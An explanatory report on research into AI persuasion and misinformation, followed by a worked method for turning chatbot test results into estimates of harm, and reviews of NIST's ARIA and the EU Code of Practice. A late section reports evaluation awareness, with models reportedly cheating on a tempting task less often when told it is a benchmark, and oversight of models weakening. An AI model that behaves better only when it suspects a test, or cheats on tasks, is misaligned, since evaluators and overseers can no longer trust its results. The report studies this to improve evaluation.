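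The models persuaded mainly by making many checkable claims. Telling them to use facts and evidence raised the average shift from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while giving them information about the participant added only 0.4. But the instruction to use facts also made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of settings, models made 22 claims per conversation and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% on average. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

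The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks like a by-product of producing so many claims. Propagandists could still exploit this, and they would not need a leading developer's model. A small open Llama model became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when a second model picked the most promising of at least 12 draft replies at each turn.

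Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied real elections by randomly assigning voters in the United States, Canada and Poland to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the American study, the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Opposition voters in Canada and Poland shifted by around ten points. The chatbots were told to be truthful, but those backing right-leaning candidates made more false claims in all three countries. According to Nature Asia (2025), the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, whereas real propagandists would not tell their targets this.

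*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. The models shifted opinion 4.6 points more. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models no longer had an advantage over debaters who had since received coaching.

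| What participants met | Sample | Comparison | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda article by GPT-3 | 8,221 Americans | No article on the claim | 19 points more agreement | Not measured |
| Chat about a policy, 2025 | 76,977 Britons | No persuasive chat | 9.4 points on average | For GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month |
| Chat about a candidate, 2025 | About 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles | A chatbot for the rival candidate | 1.5 to about 10 points | About a third remained after more than a month |
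| Chat about a policy, 2026 | 2,782 people who answered the follow-up | Chat on a neutral topic | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months |

The fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 matters for any campaign that starts long before a vote. The remaining effect is small, but it suggests that participants were not just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

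### From opinion to action

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also tested whether a conversation changes what people do. They gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a chat with a model or a professional fundraiser. Compared with people who had discussed something neutral, those who talked to the model gave 21 pence more and those who talked to a fundraiser gave 7 pence more. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could not detect either effect.

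Giving away part of an unexpected pound is a much smaller step than changing a vote or refusing a vaccine. A shift in opinion is also a poor guide to behaviour. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite earlier work in which effects on opinion and behaviour could be uncorrelated. In that work, chats packed with information, which are the best kind for changing opinions, were less effective at prompting political action.

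### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

An experiment that pays people to read or talk sets exposure at 100%. To estimate the effect on a whole population, the result has to be scaled down:

average change = e × d × r

Here e is the share of people who have the conversation, d is the immediate shift in their views, and r is the fraction of that shift that remains when they act. If 1% of voters have a chat that moves them ten points, and 40% of that shift remains on election day, the average shift across all voters is 0.04 points. Even this overestimates the effect, because participants in an experiment usually hear one side, while voters also hear from rival campaigns, friends and the news. The people most willing to discuss politics with a chatbot may also be the hardest to persuade.

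Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much difference this makes. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for whatever they liked. After four weeks, they secretly told the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. A comparison group kept the unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive chat on the same subject.

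| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open chat |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support on a yes-or-no version | 1 point | 21 points |

The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. The 40% would have been higher if the researchers had not started suggesting economic topics to all users after five weeks, when only a third of the users it was supposed to persuade had encountered basic income.

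Rare exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap. The hidden instruction raised the share of users who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those users was about 0.07 standard deviations (0.034 / 0.51), still only a fifth of the effect of the open chat. One reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income only in passing, with a median of 54 words on it per relevant conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. The effect probably also faded with time, since it was larger, at 0.099, among people whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening to raise the subject within a day of the final survey.

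Users of the biased chatbot were also more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried harder to persuade users would risk losing them.

The experiment is the best evidence so far on persuasion in everyday use, but it tested a political opinion rather than a false claim. The researchers chose an issue on which people should be easy to persuade, so the result would overstate the effect on most other issues. But they used a mild instruction and did not train the model to persuade, so a determined company might achieve a larger effect.

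### The sceptics' case

The field result fits an argument that the communication researchers Simon, Altay and Mercier made in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), nearly a year after ChatGPT's release. They argued that the three main fears about generative AI, that it will make misinformation more plentiful, better made and more personal, are overblown.

On quantity, they argued that the web already held far more false stories than anyone could read, and most people still saw few. Nir Grinberg and colleagues found in 2019 that 1% of the Twitter users they studied accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources during the 2016 American election. On this view, demand limits how much misinformation people read. The people who read a lot of it look for it because they distrust institutions or dislike the other party, and they already have plenty, so extra supply mostly competes for the same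 readers.

Propagandists could already make polished fakes with ordinary software and often chose not to. Polish can even work against them by making content look less authentic, as the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* explains. A model can write a personalised message for each voter, but it does not supply the data about voters or the means of delivering the messages, and most recipients would not pay attention anyway.

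Felix Simon defended this position against the newer experiments in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He accepts that chatbots persuade people in experiments, but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that getting someone's attention is harder. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, against $100 by traditional methods. That is a saving of 25% to 52%, compared with about 98% in Musser's figures for the cost of writing alone when nobody reviews the posts. Most of the advantage therefore disappears when a campaign also has to pay for an audience.

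*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes a similar point about what researchers measure. One post may be twice as persuasive as another, but posts often differ a thousandfold in how many people see them.

### Replies to the sceptics

The 2023 argument assumed that propagandists have to find readers, but people now take their questions to chatbots. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports a survey in which one in five American voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and about two in five had already received election details from an AI search summary. A planted story can reach these people without going viral. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that in October 2026 a fake video accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in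 Texas, of misconduct, and that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims.

Questions about elections are a small part of what people ask chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, and that 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. Those shares would still amount to 5.1 million and 100,000 conversations in every billion. The sceptics are right about the typical user, but a developer whose model gives false answers about a ballot could mislead many people.

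Propagandists can also avoid having to build a readership by placing stories in existing news outlets. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to create seven imaginary reporters and tried to place almost 100 of their stories in small and medium-sized outlets. Some outlets published them, although a story in a small outlet may still have few readers.

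Another reply is that averages hide the few people who see the most falsehoods. If 1% of users see most of them, a few hundred of those users can do serious damage. In July 2024, after a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, false claims that he was a Muslim asylum seeker spread online, and riots followed in towns across England. The case shows that a small share of the population can turn a falsehood into violence, but it also supports the sceptics, because the rumour spread without being mass-produced.

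The sceptical evidence comes largely from rich countries with strong news organisations. Where few reputable outlets publish in a language, a false story may go uncorrected, and a chatbot has fewer sources to check it against. The larger effects in Canada and Poland suggest that results from an American presidential race, in which most voters already know the candidates well, do not apply everywhere. But none of these experiments took place in a country with a very weak press, so the claim that the danger is greatest there is plausible but largely untested.

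### Doubting what is true

False text could do harm without convincing anyone if it leads people to doubt accurate reports. Politicians can exploit that doubt by dismissing real evidence as fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a genuine photograph of a crowd at a Harris rally was made with AI.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the tactic in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely called a true scandal misinformation gained support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. The researchers did most of this work before convincing AI video became common, so the tactic may now work against video too. Chatbots are not much help in checking what is real, since Ahmed reports that in tests by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, most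 could not identify AI-made pictures, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves.

If false reports are as rare as the sceptics say, general suspicion does more harm than good. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 news items a person reads are false, and that warnings about AI make them five percentage points less likely to believe each one, whether true or false. The person avoids 2.5 false beliefs but loses 47.5 true ones, so a useful warning has to help people tell false items from true ones.

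These findings show that the liar's dividend can work, but they do not show that AI-written text has reduced public trust overall. Trust in news and government was falling in many countries before ChatGPT, so a survey that finds a further fall cannot easily separate the effect of AI from other causes.

### Elections from 2024 to 2026

Reviews of the 2024 elections found little sign of the disruption that many commentators had expected from AI. The Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. It found no evidence that they had changed a result, and reached a similar conclusion about the American election. Meta said that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around that year's major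 elections. Simon and Altay, in *Generative AI and elections*, concluded that concern was overblown "in light of the available evidence".

AI was far more visible in the American midterms of November 2026. Xinhua reports that by October the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 220 AI-generated political advertisements worth more than $137 million, up from $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. One showed a Senate candidate, Abdul El-Sayed, laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11". The total is probably too low, because AI is hard to detect, but an AI-generated advertisement is not necessarily false. The average of about $620,000 per advertisement shows that campaigns pay for exposure, as they did before AI.

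The Brennan Center tested chatbots between February and August on familiar falsehoods, such as claims of rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud, and the chatbots consistently disputed them.

Two weeks after the vote, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there was still no evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments. A month earlier, Linch (2026) had judged in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that AIs' advantage over professionals probably did not extend beyond the lab.

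The absence of evidence counts against large effects but only weakly against small ones, and a one-point effect could decide a close race without any review detecting it. Nobody can rerun an election without AI, and a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. Even the eight-week experiment, which used random assignment and had 2,566 people in its final survey, found a one-point shift in yes-or-no support with a range of uncertainty from a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 3.7.

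### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

The persuasive ability that makes chatbots useful to propagandists can also weaken false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in three rounds of conversation, while a comparison group discussed something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

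The result has held up in further tests. A review that Velez and colleagues cite found an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials, and a separate experiment found that the method worked even when people thought they were talking to a person. Conspiracy theorists have often heard general objections but have rarely met someone with a specific answer to each piece of their evidence.

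Costello and colleagues then tested whether AI could also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories, in a 2026 study of 2,724 Americans who each discussed a theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version did nearly as well. Conversation with a model therefore does not by itself move people towards the truth. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories, and a later corrective chat reversed the new beliefs.

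Corrective chatbots, like propaganda, struggle to get people's attention. The participants were paid to spend several minutes defending a belief to a chatbot, which few committed believers would choose to do. Believers may be easier to reach when they ask a chatbot about a claim for their own reasons, and the answer they get then depends on how the developer trained the chatbot.

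## From test scores to a judgment of risk

A test score is the share of questions on which a model succeeded or failed. Risk, as NIST (2025) defines it, combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. *A First-Principles Based Risk Assessment Framework and the IEEE P3396 Standard* (Tong, Cortês and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar definition. Tong, Cortês and colleagues argue that assessors of generative AI should focus mainly on how its output affects people, because even a fully transparent model can produce harmful text.

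An assessor who has only a score does not know how often the situation will arise, whether anybody will catch the error, how much damage it does if nobody does, or how people would have fared without the model. When each error affects one person, the first three combine with the error rate as

expected harm = N × e × (1 − d) × s

Here N is the number of answers, e the error rate, d the share of errors that somebody catches in time, and s the average harm from an uncaught error. The assessor then repeats the calculation for whatever people would have used instead.

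### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

In a hypothetical example, a government department wants a chatbot to answer questions about benefits and expects it to give 200,000 answers a month. The department collects 1,000 answers to test questions, and a judge model flags 60 of them as false. Specialists also test the judge on answers they have already marked by hand. It flags 85% of the false ones (its sensitivity) and passes 97% of the true ones (its specificity).

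The 6% is not the chatbot's error rate, because some of the flags are wrong and the judge also misses some false answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.97 − 1) ≈ 3.7%

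About 37 of the 1,000 answers are false, and the judge flags 31 of them. It also flags 29 of the 963 true answers, so nearly half of its flags are false alarms. If 3.7% of its answers are false, the chatbot would give about 7,300 false answers a month.

Because the test had only 1,000 answers, the true rate could by chance be anywhere from roughly 1.9% to 5.5%, or 3,700 to 10,900 false answers a month. That range is too narrow because it ignores uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues give a formula that includes this uncertainty. If the specialists had marked 100 false answers and 300 true ones, the range would widen to about 0.4% to 6.5%. With 3,000 true answers instead of 300, it would be about 1.9% to 5.9%.

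True answers are worth the extra marking because they make up most of the answers the judge grades. If the judge's specificity were 96% instead of 97%, the corrected rate would be 2.5%, and at 98% it would be 4.8%. Sensitivity matters much less here. Raising it from 75% to 95% lowers the corrected rate only from 4.2% to 3.3%.

The invented figures are realistic. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% when it judged whether comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. Many judges are less accurate, and the correction becomes unstable when its divisor (0.82 in the invented example) is small.

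*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that this number can also change with the model whose answers the judge is marking. On a set of biology questions, one judge's number was 0.38 for answers by the model Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. Applying the same correction to both models can even reverse which of them looks better. So if the department's supplier replaces the model behind the chatbot, the specialists need to mark a new set of answers.

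### When the tests find nothing

The department also runs 3,000 tests for toxicity, and none produces a toxic answer. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no toxic answers is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%, so at the usual 95% confidence the department can rule out only rates above that. At 0.1%, there would be 200 toxic answers a month. This is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero.

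Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how far a clean result should change an assessor's mind. By that method, 3,000 clean tests are about 4.5 times as likely if the true rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%, so they are useful evidence for the lower rate. But they are only 1.16 times as likely at 0.005% as at 0.01%, so they hardly help distinguish those rates. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 clean prompts could not double the odds that the true rate is half a given rate, rather than the given rate itself, once the given rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

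Better-designed tests can be much more informative than additional ordinary prompts. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. According to Kaur, one failed attempt at this attack is as informative as about 4,400 clean results from ordinary prompts for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 tries. An attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models doesn't help distinguish them, however high its success rate.

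Testers can also send a model the same request many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when the software always chose the most likely word. Across 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

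Drawing so many samples takes a lot of computation, so the researchers altered each model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sampled from it, and weighted each sample. If the unsafe version writes a harmful answer once in ten tries and the original would write it once in 10,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's internals, which a department that rents a commercial chatbot would not have.

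A clean result is also only as reliable as the judge that produced it. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that when a judge flags nothing, nobody can put a limit on the true rate without separate evidence from people. If the specialists found that the toxicity judge flags only one toxic answer in five, the limit would rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, or 1,000 toxic answers a month.

### From errors to a decision

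Some false answers matter more than others. Suppose 90% of the questions are general, such as which documents to bring, and 10% are personal, such as whether the user still qualifies or when an appeal is due. The table assumes that users or later checks catch 70% of false answers, and that an uncaught false answer causes someone to lose a payment 1% of the time on general questions and 10% of the time on personal ones. It also assumes that human staff give wrong answers to 5% of each kind of question.

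| | General questions | Personal questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a month | 180,000 | 20,000 |
| Flags in the test | 42 of 900 | 18 of 100 |
| Corrected error rate | 2.0% | 18.3% |
| False answers a month | 3,660 | 3,660 |
| False answers nobody catches | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Payments lost with the chatbot | 11 | 110 |
| Payments lost with staff | 27 | 30 |

The chatbot gives fewer false answers than the staff would (7,300 against 10,000), but it causes people to lose more than twice as many payments (121 against 57). The best arrangement is to let the chatbot answer general questions and pass personal ones to staff, which reduces the number of lost payments to 41.

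This conclusion is more reliable than the overall error rate. Allowing for chance in the test, the chatbot's error rate is between 0.4% and 3.7% on general questions and between 9% and 27% on personal ones, so the staff's 5% lies outside both ranges. The weakest assumption is that people catch 70% of the chatbot's mistakes, since users often trust a fluent answer. But on general questions, the chatbot would do less harm than the staff as long as people missed fewer than about 74% of its false answers.

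The comparison would change if staff were hard to reach. If 4% of people with personal questions gave up waiting, and a tenth of those lost a payment, the losses with staff would rise from 30 to 110, the same as with the chatbot. Others might ask a general-purpose chatbot instead. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports that such chatbots gave mixed results on benefits questions and often risked confidently giving incorrect information.

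Staff could also use a chatbot. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* summarises a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, in which a chatbot raised benefits caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains on the hardest cases. A department that only compared a chatbot with unaided staff would miss this option.

For toxic answers, detection counts only if a filter blocks the message before the user sees it. A user who notices that an answer is false can avoid the harm, but a user who reads an insult has already been harmed. With 180,000 answers a month, the upper limit is 180 toxic ones, and a filter that stops nine in ten would let through at most 18. That holds only if the filter and the classifier used to score the test are different and miss different toxic answers.

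Staff are sometimes abusive too. If complaints suggest that they insult about nine people in every 180,000 conversations, an upper limit of 18 for the chatbot does not show whether it is better or worse than they are. Another 3,000 clean tests would halve that limit to nine. It would be sensible to run those tests, launch the chatbot for general questions with a separate filter, and agree beforehand how many confirmed insults would be enough to switch it off.

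### Why misinformation does not fit

This calculation works for false or toxic answers because each one goes to a particular person. Mass-produced misinformation does most of its harm to the public at large, for example by changing votes or making people doubt accurate news. Nobody knows how many propagandists use a given model, and the harm is not proportional to the number of texts. The tester therefore has no usable figure for N, d or s.

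Testers instead measure capability, refusals and uplift. They test capability through simulated influence campaigns and persuasion experiments, such as those that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in Science. For refusals, they measure how often the released model declines to help. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools they already had. It comes closest to risk because it includes a baseline.

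A model's measured uplift depends on the baseline. Suppose a team of propagandists writes 400 usable posts a day by hand, 1,900 with a free open model and 2,000 with a new commercial one. The new model's uplift is 1,600 posts a day over writing by hand, but only 100 over the free model. Baselines also go out of date. AISI found that recent open models do about as well at hacking tasks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. If the gap is similar for propaganda, much of a new model's uplift over free tools would disappear within a year, though the total amount of propaganda could still grow.

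Uplift does not always lead to harm, since extra posts may find no readers. A model that gives professionals little uplift might help an amateur a lot. A developer can reasonably add safeguards because uplift is high, but cannot use it to calculate how many votes would change.

### When the test does not match real use

A calculation like the department's also fails if the test is unlike the job. Kaur lists three conditions for generalising from test to job. The sample must be large enough, the prompts must resemble those users will write, and a good result must reflect how the model behaves in general rather than practice at passing the test.

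The last condition fails if test questions leak into the training data. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 test questions were in the training data of the chatbot's model, and the chatbot answered all of those correctly. The 37 false answers would then come from the other 800 questions, which gives an error rate of 4.6% on new questions, or about 9,100 false answers a month. Keeping the questions private helps, as does writing new ones about rules that changed after the model's training ended.

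An unrepresentative mix of prompts can distort the error estimate more. If 30% of real questions were personal instead of 10%, and the chatbot answered all of them, its overall error rate would be 6.9% and the payments lost on personal questions would triple from 110 to about 330. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request in ordinary ways, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

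Benefits rules also depend on where people live. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a test of models on SNAP, the main American food assistance programme, explains that states run the programme and that in ten of them counties do. A chatbot that scores well on one state's income limits or work requirements may therefore be wrong about another's.

A test in English is also weak evidence about answers in other languages. A Rutgers study found that only 11 of 56 SNAP websites had a chatbot, and only four of those supported Spanish. If such a chatbot is worse in Spanish but few test questions are in Spanish, the overall rate will barely reflect the problem. The department should test each language separately and check the judge in each, because a judge may miss more errors in a language it handles less well.

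### Models that suspect a test

Some models work out that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Any test score is a poor guide to a model's behaviour with users if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than its authors had expected. In 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

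A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and still behave the same way, so the 96% does not show that the test results were wrong. Anthropic's own figures are more worrying. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, a judge found signs inside the model linking its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

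*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, using a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the older Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. On this evidence, tests can make a model look safer than it is.

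Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found the reverse in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks, and all six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the test changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

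These experiments tested agents performing tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about false or abusive answers. A benefits chatbot could give such answers more or less often in use than in tests, and adding test questions would not remove that difference. Kaur notes that if a model behaves one way whenever its input looks like a test, all its test answers reflect that one behavior, so even thousands of them may reveal little about how it behaves elsewhere.

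The department could instead start with a small launch and grade a random sample of real conversations. If the judge flagged 90 of 1,000 real answers instead of 60, the corrected rate would double to 7.3%, and chance alone would probably not explain the increase. Harder questions or a judge that does worse on real answers could also cause it. But the department could stop relying on the lower figure without knowing the cause.

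### What NIST and the EU ask for

NIST's programme for this problem is Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, or ARIA. NIST (2024) describes it as research to help evaluators improve their methods, so ARIA does not certify products. Five organisations submitted seven AI applications to the pilot, which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*.

The pilot tested applications at three levels. In model testing, evaluators used fixed prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, and in field testing, people used it for an everyday purpose. One of the three scenarios, Pathfinder, used trip planning as a proxy for the risk that a model confidently states something false. For example, red-teamers tried to get driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.

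NIST combined the judgements of expert annotators with the testers' impressions into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher number means more risk. One application scored 0.72 on Pathfinder in model testing, 2.36 in field testing and 2.88 in red teaming. Model testing, which uses fixed prompts, would on its own have made the application look much safer than it did when people used it. The application's overall score was 2.88, the highest of the three. The same was true in all three of NIST's published examples, so a good result at one level of testing did not offset a bad result at another.

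Field testing also collects some of the information that the benefits department had to guess. NIST asked users whether the application had given them false travel information, whether they trusted it and how likely they were to take the trip. Comparing those answers with the annotators' verdicts would show how many errors users miss. But ARIA does not track what happens to users afterwards, and its scores do not measure risk as NIST defines it, which is probability multiplied by consequence. In 111 of their 741 first-round judgements on whether an application had broken its rules, the annotators could not decide.

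The programme is still active. NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations on 18 September 2026.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. As adopted, the Act allows the European Commission to fine developers from August 2026. The code's safety chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models and covers "systemic" risks, meaning those that could do large-scale harm across the EU.

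| | ARIA | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Applications that organisations submit | Developers of the most capable models who sign |
| Main task | Test an application in realistic use | Identify, estimate and limit systemic risks |
| Hallucination | Pathfinder scenario | Not named as a systemic risk |
| Toxicity | No scenario of its own in the pilot | Not named as a systemic risk |
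| Misinformation | No scenario of its own in the pilot | Partly covered by "harmful manipulation" |
| Limit on acceptable risk | None | The developer sets it and has to justify it |

The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, so it covers influence operations but not a chatbot's unintended error about a benefit. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. A developer could therefore decide that false medical answers to millions of people qualify, but the Code does not require it to.

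Developers have to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, which is closer to a judgment of risk than an ARIA score is. The Code allows them to express these estimates in words as well as numbers. The harm manipulation does to the public is hard to measure, so a developer is likely to rely on capability tests instead and define its limits by what the model can do.
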